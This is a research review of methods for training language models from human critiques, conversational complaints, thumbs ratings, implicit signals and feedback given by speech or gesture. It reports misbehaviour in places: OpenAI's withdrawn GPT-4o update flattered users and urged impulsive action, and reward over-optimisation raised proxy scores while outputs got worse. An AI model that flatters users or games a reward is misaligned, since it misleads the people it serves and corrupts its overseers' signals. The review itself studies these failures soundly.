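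The table compares first answers after training. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the two writing tests, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | Reward only | Critiques in the conversation | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
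| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat training on rewards alone on every test, by a wide margin on the puzzles and by 2 to 4 points on MATH500. Critiques may help most when the test closely resembles the training tasks, as it does for the puzzles. They also got the model to abandon failing strategies, such as declaring every problem infeasible. Imitating only the correct revisions, much as Scheurer's group did, worked less well than self-distillation.

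A further experiment tested whether elaboration helps by replacing each critique with a sentence stating only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. With self-distillation, the full critiques led this model to better first and second answers than the one-sentence verdicts did, on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

Qwen3-235B, a model with about 29 times as many parameters as the Llama model being trained, wrote all of these critiques. A strong critic that sees a wrong solution may put part of the right one into its critique, so some of the gain may come from passing on the larger model's knowledge. People's critiques are likely to be shorter and less consistent, and nobody can expect a person to criticise every attempt in a training run. Song and colleagues expect that feedback from real users, who often criticise answers in conversation without being asked, would need filtering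 because it may be noisy or subjective.

### Updating a reward model with a few expert critiques

If expert critiques are scarce, a reward model can do most of the scoring and the expert can correct the reward model from time to time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks without a checkable answer. "Online" means that the feedback concerns the policy's latest outputs. A proxy reward model, built from the same model as the policy, gives the rewards. The version that worked best goes as follows:

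1. The expert writes critiques of several thousand early outputs and scores them. The proxy learns to reproduce the critiques and the scores.
2. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert criticises and scores a batch of the policy's new outputs.
4. The proxy learns from the new batch, and training continues from step 2.

The repeated updates are necessary because of over-optimisation, in which the policy's proxy score keeps rising while its outputs get worse. Each new batch trains the proxy on the faults the policy has developed since the last one.

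In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Ye and Benton measured success as

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The best score came from having the expert score every output, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. For stories, this raised the score by 39 points out of 100, so recovering 80% of that gap means a gain of about 31 points.

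| Source of the reward | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with critiques or rubrics in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, small batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, large batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

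Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt required the fewest critiques, but it stopped helping after the first update or two, and for research plans it did no better than the plain proxy. Choosing outputs on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert did not make the proxy agree with the expert more than choosing outputs at random did.

The proxy trained on the expert's full critiques remained useful for far longer than a reward model trained only on the expert's scores for stories. The score-only model had as many training examples as the proxy in the large-batch condition, but it led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. Part of the difference may come from the proxy reasoning in writing before it gives a score, since the score-only model outputs a number directly.

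Another version left out the expert's scores. The proxy scored a story with access to the expert's critique, then learned to produce the same assessment without it, which is self-distillation applied to the judge. This worked as well as training with the expert's scores included. That would make the task easier for human experts, who could write critiques without having to keep their scores consistent.

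But the experts were also AI models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The same models judged the final quality, so the results show that the policy learned to satisfy them, but not that readers liked the stories more or that researchers would use the plans. The experiments cover only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

People would also need a lot of time to write this many critiques. The smallest fine-tuning condition for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. If a person needs ten minutes to read and criticise a story, the first batch would take 500 hours and each update another 250. A laboratory could pay for this work if the skill were important, but a few specialists could not do it in their spare time.

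### Critiques and edits from thousands of people

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, provides the largest body of evidence on critiques written by people. More than 7,000 annotators critiqued answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. Each critique had to open with a verdict in a fixed form (verification), from "The response is not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", and continue in free text (elaboration). Critiques had to be 2 to 10 sentences long. Annotators could look up facts but not use a language model, and they saw a second answer to the same prompt before finishing, which made them less harsh about small faults.

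Three to five people wrote a critique of each answer. Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most, because someone who disagreed with the rest had usually missed or misunderstood something. Even people who agreed on the verdict often noticed different faults, so three critiques were more useful than one. A separate group then edited answers to follow the critiques, working only on those of middling quality because a perfect answer needs no editing and a useless one has to be rewritten. This produced critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

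The editing caused more trouble than the critiques. Many editors at first ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the critiques lengthened the answers slightly. The team had the tasks with bad edits redone and kept those edits as examples of what to avoid. It had not asked editors to record which critiques they used, so it later used a language model to infer this from the editors' summaries of their changes, though a tick box beside each critique would have been simpler.

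Wang and colleagues used this data to train one model to write critiques and another to edit answers in response. The editing model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critiques pointed out clear faults. Human edits leave most of an answer as it was, so a model trained to imitate them token by token does well by copying. Reinforcement learning eliminated this behavior, using a reward model trained on good edits paired with either bad edits or unchanged answers.

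How much the critiques helped depended on how hard the prompts were. The table shows scores on two automatic tests, taken before the reinforcement learning, for a 70-billion-parameter model's original answers and for edited versions of them.

| Answers | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
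| Edited with critiques | 64.4 | 86.4 |

On easy prompts, an editor model did better without critiques. On difficult prompts, editing helped only when critiques guided it, but the evidence for this advantage is suggestive because those scores are uncertain by about 1.5 points in either direction.

The full system also generated several answers and many critiques, and used a reward model to choose the best result. In a small test, annotators compared the system's answers with the original model's on 44 valid prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, preferred the original model's on 7, and rated 21 about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

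Fine-tuning the original model directly on the system's answers also raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4, without any critiques at the time of answering. Critiques can't account for all of the gain, because choosing the best of 16 ordinary answers with a reward model reached 88.5.

Many of the trained critic's critiques described an answer's quality without suggesting an improvement, and the editing model could act on only about two in ten. The people whose feedback trained the critic were asked to comment on helpfulness, starting with a verdict, but were not required to propose a change. Teams that want usable critiques should probably ask people explicitly to name the most serious fault, quote the words that contain it, and say what should replace them. The results on easy and difficult prompts suggest reserving this work for prompts that are hard for the model and using a quick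 rating or comparison for the rest.

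## Using the feedback people give in ordinary conversation

A user who gets the $13 answer to the school-order problem might reply that 15% of 80 is 12. The reply costs the developer nothing and contains much of what a paid critic would write. But users send such messages to get a better answer, not to train a model, so a developer who wants to learn from them has to find them in ordinary conversations, work out what they mean and decide whether they are right.

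### Five kinds of reply

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted this feedback into five categories. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. After they excluded conversations that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. The examples below are replies a user might send after the $13 answer.

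| Category | Example | Cases out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I want to know what each class owes after the discount" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the discount?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, 15% of 80 is 12" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

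Developers can use these replies in different ways. If a rephrased request gets a better answer, the old and new answers form a comparison. A correction is close to a critique, while "That's wrong" is only a negative label. A request for clarification is harder to interpret, since the answer may have been on the right track but incomplete. Thanks are rare, probably because thanking a model, unlike correcting it, doesn't get the user a better answer.

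People seem to give more of this feedback than they used to. Earlier researchers found only 11 cases in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, although the chatbot made 48 errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled whole conversations and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. However, it is sometimes hard to tell feedback from a new request. Two of these researchers agreed on whether a message contained feedback with a kappa of 0.70, and on the exact category with a kappa of 0.60.

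Language models have trouble with the same boundary. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2024 marked 134 passages as feedback in the 300 conversations, and 58 of those passages matched the human labels. Many of the others were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, got a general description and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which could be a new question or a sign that the description had left something out. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in whole conversations, and 39% of what it marked was not feedback.

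Some methods may not need such a clean separation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that trains on users' follow-up messages. In the paper's examples, the training signal was close to zero when the follow-up had nothing to do with the model's answer.

In the first training results, training on examples that users liked worked only slightly better than training on random conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,448 examples that users had received well. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of the original pretrained model 78% of the time. Training on the same number of random conversations gave 75%, so most of the gain came from learning to hold a conversation at all. Adding examples that users had criticised raised the result from 78% to 79%.

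### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues doubted that praise was a safe signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. The researchers also trained models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results. One model, Vicuna-7B, did no better on an easy test and worse on a hard one.

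They then tested whether the content of complaints was more useful than the fact that a user had complained. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had criticised an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write a replacement, given either the original request alone or the request, the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on the replacements. GPT-4 then scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

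| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint → with | WildBench, without complaint → with |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints increased three of the four scores on short questions but lowered all four on complex ones. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below 26.0, its score before any training.

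Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear about what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe suits that person, but a model trained to give it in response to the first message learns to add conditions that users haven't mentioned.

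### The reply of 2026

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints help and that AI judges miss the benefit. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback.

Real users supplied the feedback in 1,000 cases. For another 2,000, an AI model inserted errors into good answers to 500 hard prompts, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting a crucial detail, and then wrote the complaint a user might have made. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions.

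| Feedback and model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge chose the only corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real users, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |

The last column covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint and the other revision did not.

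The judge could recognise the planted errors when the answers differed in little else, choosing the original over the flawed answer at least 96.6% of the time. Revisions made without feedback included more changes to style, and the judge seems to have given this polish more weight than the remaining error.

Judging was also harder when the judge could not have fixed the error itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors that Gemini had fixed without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors that it had fixed only with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as a sign that users provide information the models lack, which would explain both why the feedback is valuable and why judges overlook it.

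The results on real users are weaker evidence than they look. The revising model was given the complaint it was meant to resolve, which gave it an advantage over a model without that information. The judge that chose between revisions was given the conversation but not the complaint, so it may not have had enough information about what this user wanted. Filtering reduced this problem. A model removed complaints that reflected one person's taste or situation, which were about half of the total, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In the 2025 study, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 19% of LMSYS cases when given just the original request, but in 48% when given the complaint too. The result therefore depends heavily on what the judge is given, although even 48% shows no advantage for the answer written with the complaint.

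The jump from 70% to 89% may be real, but it is also uncertain because it depends on a model's verdicts, which people often disagreed with. On 63 real cases, human and model verdicts on whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed with a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on 94 planted errors. No person judged which of two revisions was better overall, because the researchers found this too difficult with such long, technical answers.

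The planted errors provide firmer evidence that accurate feedback helps a model fix an answer. They don't show how often real users are accurate, since the model that wrote the complaints had exact information about each error. The 2026 study also didn't train any models, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training. GPT-4 scored both tests in the 2025 study and rated the complaint-trained models higher on one of them, so a general bias against these models can't explain their losses on WildBench, though a bias that appears mainly on hard questions could.

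Both findings may be right. A complaint can improve the answer it concerns, but training on the improved answer can still make a model worse at following clear requests. A team could test this by keeping only complaints that would apply to anyone who sent the same prompt, training on the results, and having people check the answers.

### How much the complaint has to say

For the planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied the content of the feedback. The table shows the percentage of errors each model fixed.

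| Feedback | Example | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| States only that the answer is wrong | "Nope." | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Names the problem | "Check your if statement." | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Tells the model how to fix it | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The small model benefited about a third as much from being told only "wrong" as from a full correction, and about half as much from being told what the problem was. This supports the earlier evidence that models learn more from critiques than from verdicts, and suggests that an assistant could usefully ask "What should it have been?" after a user objects.

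The differences for the large model are less certain, because the two weaker kinds of feedback were tried on only 400 errors. A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives lower success rates for this model: 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% with the problem named. The three conditions rank in the same order, but for answers that had reversed cause and effect, a bare "wrong" lowered the success rate by about 5 points. A model told only that something is wrong may change a part that was right.

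### Learning from users every night

One misread reaction does little harm among 20,000 conversations, but it can do a lot when a model learns from a few people. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small model that shopped for a simulated user in a mock online store. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Its test score started at about 13 out of 100.

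When attempts were accepted based on their true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work instead, the score averaged 55 on day 7 but 27 on day 14. The score also declined when the self-judging model could see the user's reaction, and five such runs that continued for a year ended at an average of 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to read users' reactions. An early version worked fairly well with users who reacted as bluntly as the program told them to. The next version faced more realistic users and mistook politeness for approval. It gave the top score to the reaction of a user who, after the shopping model had failed to buy anything, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Three of the five runs learned from such messages on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 by the next day, and never recovered.

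A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and departures for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their training examples were failures. Clear approval was so rare that these runs gained only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 from true outcomes. Kongsilp did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

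Reading feedback carefully doesn't help when the user doesn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order correctly, and they often thanked it sincerely after a failure. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models trained this way fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks probably explain only part of the fall.

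Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives a cleaner comparison, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those finished with scores between 0 and 3. Among the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never accepted an example.

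These models were very small, and in the store they mostly learned to complete a purchase, a behavior that a few bad examples could undo. Larger models doing subtler work may be harder to disrupt. The third reader's labelling guide also contained an example almost identical to the polite message that had caused the earlier collapse, so that reader's success in the store was not an independent test. Still, Kongsilp's advice to trust a user's verdict only when the user could check the result seems sound for models of any size.

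### Clicks, edits and silence

Users' actions might be more honest feedback than what they write. Kongsilp suggests learning from purchases, returns, edits and cancellations, because people don't do these things to be polite. However, these actions are often ambiguous.

| Signal | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer is correct | The answer is pleasant to read |
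| Copying the answer | The user finds it useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Editing the answer | The original was wrong | The user is adapting it to their own situation |
| Leaving | The user has what they need | The user has given up |

An edit is usually the most informative kind of feedback people give in conversation, because it produces a second version that the developer can treat as a correction. Leaving without a word is probably the least informative.

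*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems with training a reward model on implicit feedback, such as whether a user copies an answer. The data contain no definite negatives, since a user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it. Some answers are also more likely than others to prompt an action. People probably copy code more often than advice about a family quarrel, however good the advice is, so a reward model trained on copying could learn to prefer code. Standard methods for learning from positive examples alone don't solve this second problem, because they often assume that every good answer is equally likely to prompt an action.

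### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is at least a deliberate judgement, and ChatGPT users give many of them. In April 2025 these ratings contributed to a well-known failure in which ChatGPT became sycophantic, which OpenAI describes most fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, with several reward signals. The April update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users, like paid raters, sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

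Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

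In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the shift came from the thumbs data.

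OpenAI's testing of the update was itself flawed because thumbs ratings were among the measures in its trial with users. If users rewarded flattery during training, they could reward it again in the test. Checking a model trained on thumbs data requires other evidence, such as the sycophancy tests that OpenAI said it would add. The company also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

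Thumbs ratings can still help a team find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it makes sense to send those conversations to raters who can check the answers before the team uses them for training. A sample of thumbs-up conversations needs the same check, because a user may be satisfied with a confident wrong answer.

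## Choosing between text, speech and other media

In most studies so far, people read a model's output on a screen and typed or clicked their feedback. Voice assistants and robots use other media. A rater might hear an answer through a loudspeaker, and the owner of a household robot might correct it by pushing its arm. Two separate questions are whether people judge an output differently when it reaches them in another medium and whether a model can learn more or less from feedback given in another medium.

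Only an experiment that changes the medium and keeps the content the same can show whether the medium affects people's ratings or the usefulness of their comments. If a voice assistant gets lower ratings from its users than a chatbot does, speech may be the cause, but the two products also get different questions, give different answers and attract different people. Similarly, if spoken comments are more useful than typed ones, the speakers may just have had more to say.

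### The PRISM conversations

The most thorough experiment on reading and hearing takes its material from PRISM, the dataset that supplied the South African example. PRISM contains 8,011 typed conversations, collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations on any topic, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn.

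Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what counted as a good answer, because they wanted to record differences of opinion. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. The participants all spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges from the PRISM conversations on any topic and converted both answers in each exchange to speech with the same neutral synthetic voice. They recruited 106 people in the US, assigned them at random to read or listen, and dropped the 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 94 judged up to 20 pairs each, giving about nine judgements per pair in each medium.

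The two groups otherwise followed almost the same procedure. Everyone read the earlier part of the conversation, then received the two answers one after the other, with the order balanced across raters. Listeners had to play each recording to the end once and could then replay it. Everyone rated both answers on a hidden slider like PRISM's and then chose one answer or a tie.

For each pair, Broukhim and colleagues counted the answer with the higher average mark as the winner. The readers' winner matched the listeners' in 53 of the 100 pairs, and about 50 would match by chance.

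The three pairs of answers on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggest some reasons for the difference. In the first, someone had asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one answer gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, but listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58, and one complained that the longer answer "went off course". In the second pair, a wrestling storyline meant to last six months crowned its champion after three and then broke off. Readers scored it well below the other answer, but listeners scored it well above, probably because it told a better story and its structure was hard to check by ear. In the third, a film recommendation continued into an invented dialogue. Readers could skip the extra text and gave the answer 68 points, but listeners had to hear it and gave the answer 34.

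These are extreme cases, but the written reasons for all the judgements show the same pattern. Listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often, and readers mentioned "detail" more often.

### How much the medium changed

The 53% figure suggests a larger effect of medium than the evidence supports. With 100 pairs, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Many pairs were also close, so a few different raters could have changed the winner. Agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a large gap in both media. For 30 of the prompts, they also split the raters within each medium into random halves. The two halves picked the same winner 54% of the time among readers and 56% among listeners. Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, so these figures are not an exact benchmark, but they show that much of the disagreement would have occurred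 without any change of medium.

Better evidence comes from a statistical model of the individual judgements, which separates the effect of the medium from differences between raters. On average, the medium moved the gap between two answers by only 1.7 points, which could be chance, but the model fitted much better when the effect could vary between prompts. The standard deviation of these effects was about 13 points. If they follow a bell curve, the medium moved the gap by more than 13 points, in one direction or the other, on about a third of the prompts.

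It is also hard to predict which prompts will be affected. The type of request did not reliably predict the size of the effect, and the difference in answer length explained only about 5% of the variation. The winning answer changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Listeners had read the previous turn but heard the answers, which may have made it harder to connect the two.

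The medium also affected how people used the scale. When readers declared a winner, their marks for the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points (median 34), compared with 27.9 points (median 20) for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues call this a narrower decision threshold among listeners. But on the 30 prompts for which they report ties, both groups declared a tie about a third of the time, so listeners may have given the answers more similar marks without being more willing to pick a winner.

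Readers and listeners both gave longer answers higher marks, as earlier studies of text would suggest, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Listeners can't see at a glance how long an answer is, and every extra sentence takes up more of their time.

Both groups also gave higher marks to whichever answer came second, a recency effect. The effect was about equally strong in text and speech, so it seems to result from presenting answers one at a time, not from speech itself. Teams can avoid this with text by putting the answers side by side, but recordings have to be played one after the other.

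### Other voices

The gaps may be smaller because a flat voice makes all answers sound alike. Broukhim and colleagues tested this with three more voices, 48 new raters and 30 of the prompts. The table shows the average gap in marks when raters declared a winner.

| How the raters received the answers | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Text | 41.4 |
| Original voice | 29.3 |
| Male voice from the same software | 28.1 |
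| Female voice from different software | 26.1 |
| Voice with pitch that varied nearly twice as much as the original | 36.7 |

The most expressive voice produced gaps closer to those for text, but it also spoke faster and came from different software, and the difference between its results and those of the original voice could be due to chance. In another test, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. The gap stayed small when one voice read both speakers but came close to the gap for text when each speaker had a separate voice. Nearly half the raters in the one-voice group barely varied their marks, but the gap was still small among the slower, more careful half. A monotonous presentation therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

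Listeners who rated a recording's sound quality higher also rated its content higher, although the instructions distinguished the two. The effects of length and order remained after adjusting for sound quality.

These results apply to American raters and to synthetic speech made from answers that models wrote to be read. The experiment also left out offensive material and refusals, so it provides no evidence about safety judgements. Answers written to be spoken, with natural emphasis and pauses, might produce different results.

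In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) found that people were less satisfied with the length of answers when they heard them than when they read them. Participants rated 80 GPT-4 answers from 0 to 2, in text or in speech. The average rating for suitable length was 1.70 in text and 1.44 in speech. When listeners marked an answer down for its length, they found it too long 90% of the time. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness were almost the same in both, but they averaged at least 1.95, so the scale left little room for a difference.

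Longer answers still scored better with Broukhim's listeners. The two findings can both be true, because adding a few words may improve a short PRISM answer but make a long GPT-4 answer tiring to hear.

Cho and colleagues also collected 20,000 comparisons from people who could only listen, and trained two small models on them. When the trained models were also given suitable instructions, their answers won or tied against the original models' in about three quarters of comparisons. The experiment shows that listeners' judgements can make a model better at speaking. It doesn't show that they work better than readers' judgements of the same answers, because the researchers didn't compare the trained models with models trained on readers' choices.

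### Typed and spoken comments

The medium in which people answer has had less careful study. People often say more when they speak. Ponochevnyi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Me Through It*, asked people to imagine a chart and tell an assistant how to draw it. Spoken instructions averaged 175 words and typed ones 80. Some of the extra words repeated or corrected what the speaker had just said. The speakers and typists were different people, and the researchers asked the speakers clarifying questions, which probably added to the length.

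The same study trained one chart-drawing system on 76 of the spoken instructions and another on 76 typed ones. The first did better on both spoken and typed requests. However, the typed instructions came from an older dataset in which people described a chart they could see, in about 10 words on average. Because the task and the amount of detail differed along with the medium, the comparison can't show that speech caused the advantage.

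Spoken comments usually pass through a speech recogniser, which makes mistakes. In *Say What?* (2026), 919 programming students typed or spoke a description of the code they wanted. On two of three problems, typed descriptions were more likely to work first time than unedited spoken ones. Spoken descriptions did as well as typed ones when students corrected the transcript before sending it. Students chose whether to speak and whether to edit, so part of the difference may reflect how careful they were.

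*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) allows a tighter comparison because it put typing errors and speech-input errors into the same questions. On arithmetic and coding tasks, models scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower with the speech errors. The drop in scores depended mainly on how many of the question's original tokens survived. This suggests that a misheard number would be especially harmful in a critique, where "15%" might be the whole correction.

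Some models process sound directly instead of using a transcript. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) played models a question along with a misleading instruction, given either as text or as synthetic speech with the same words. Speech misled them more. On school mathematics problems, one measure of how easily a model was misled rose from 2.2 with text to 14.4 with speech for GPT-4o-Mini, and from 40.5 to 79.6 for Qwen2-Audio, a smaller open model. If that also holds for corrections, a model may be more likely to accept a user's wrong correction when it is spoken than when it is typed.

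All four studies concern requests or instructions, and none used spoken feedback on outputs to train a model. There seems to be no controlled experiment from 2025 or 2026 comparing models trained on typed and spoken criticism of the same outputs. For now, speech is best seen as a way to get longer comments, with no proven advantage for training.

### Pushes and facial reactions

People can also correct a robot with their hands. In Metz and colleagues' framework, all feedback starts as a measurement, which may come from a button, a slider or a sensor. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the sensors record where, when and how far the arm moved, but not why. The person might want to keep liquids away from electronics, or might just want to reach the keyboard. Saying "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" gives the reason but not the distance. The two kinds of correction should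 complement each other, but there is little controlled evidence on which one teaches a given correction better.

Facial reactions require no effort from the person. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded, but not that a program would learn from those reactions.

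In the first stage, a neural network learns to predict the taxi's reward from viewers' head movements and facial muscle activity just before and after each event. The network receives no information about the task, so it can also be used for a different task. In the second stage, a new person watches an agent, and the network's predictions indicate which events that person seems to like.

Six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of event using only the recordings of faces, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also did better than chance. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi did better than a random driver for nine of them, and for seven it ended up favouring a reward ranking that led to the best behaviour. The network also worked for a robot sorting rubbish, where its scores, averaged over the observers, put eight recorded attempts in roughly the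 right order (a rank correlation of 0.70).

In the taxi task, the program had to choose one of six possible orders of three events, which takes at most 2.6 bits of information. A whole session of watching someone's face therefore provided little more information than a single five-point rating can. Cui and colleagues expect facial reactions to be less informative than deliberate feedback over the same time. Their observers also gave the taxi their full attention, while a person at home may be smiling because of a phone call. A smile can also express frustration. The researchers warn that companies could record people's reactions without consent, for example to make political messages more persuasive, and that a network may misread the reactions of people from groups that were rare in its training data.

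### Showing and telling

A teacher who shows instead of telling changes both the medium and the form of feedback. Two experiments with human learners suggest when showing and telling work. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people in a game where a learner steered a robot towards coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher who knew the values gave feedback after each round, either by sending chat messages or by playing the round again while the learner watched. Some teachers could see the shapes and colours on the learner's screen, and others saw only the values. The table shows the learners' average final scores.

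| What the teacher saw | Chat | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Values, shapes and colours | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People without a teacher also scored 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours apparently didn't help. That teacher could only write messages like "top left corner is the best", which were no use in the next round. A demonstration still worked because the learner could see which shapes the teacher had collected.

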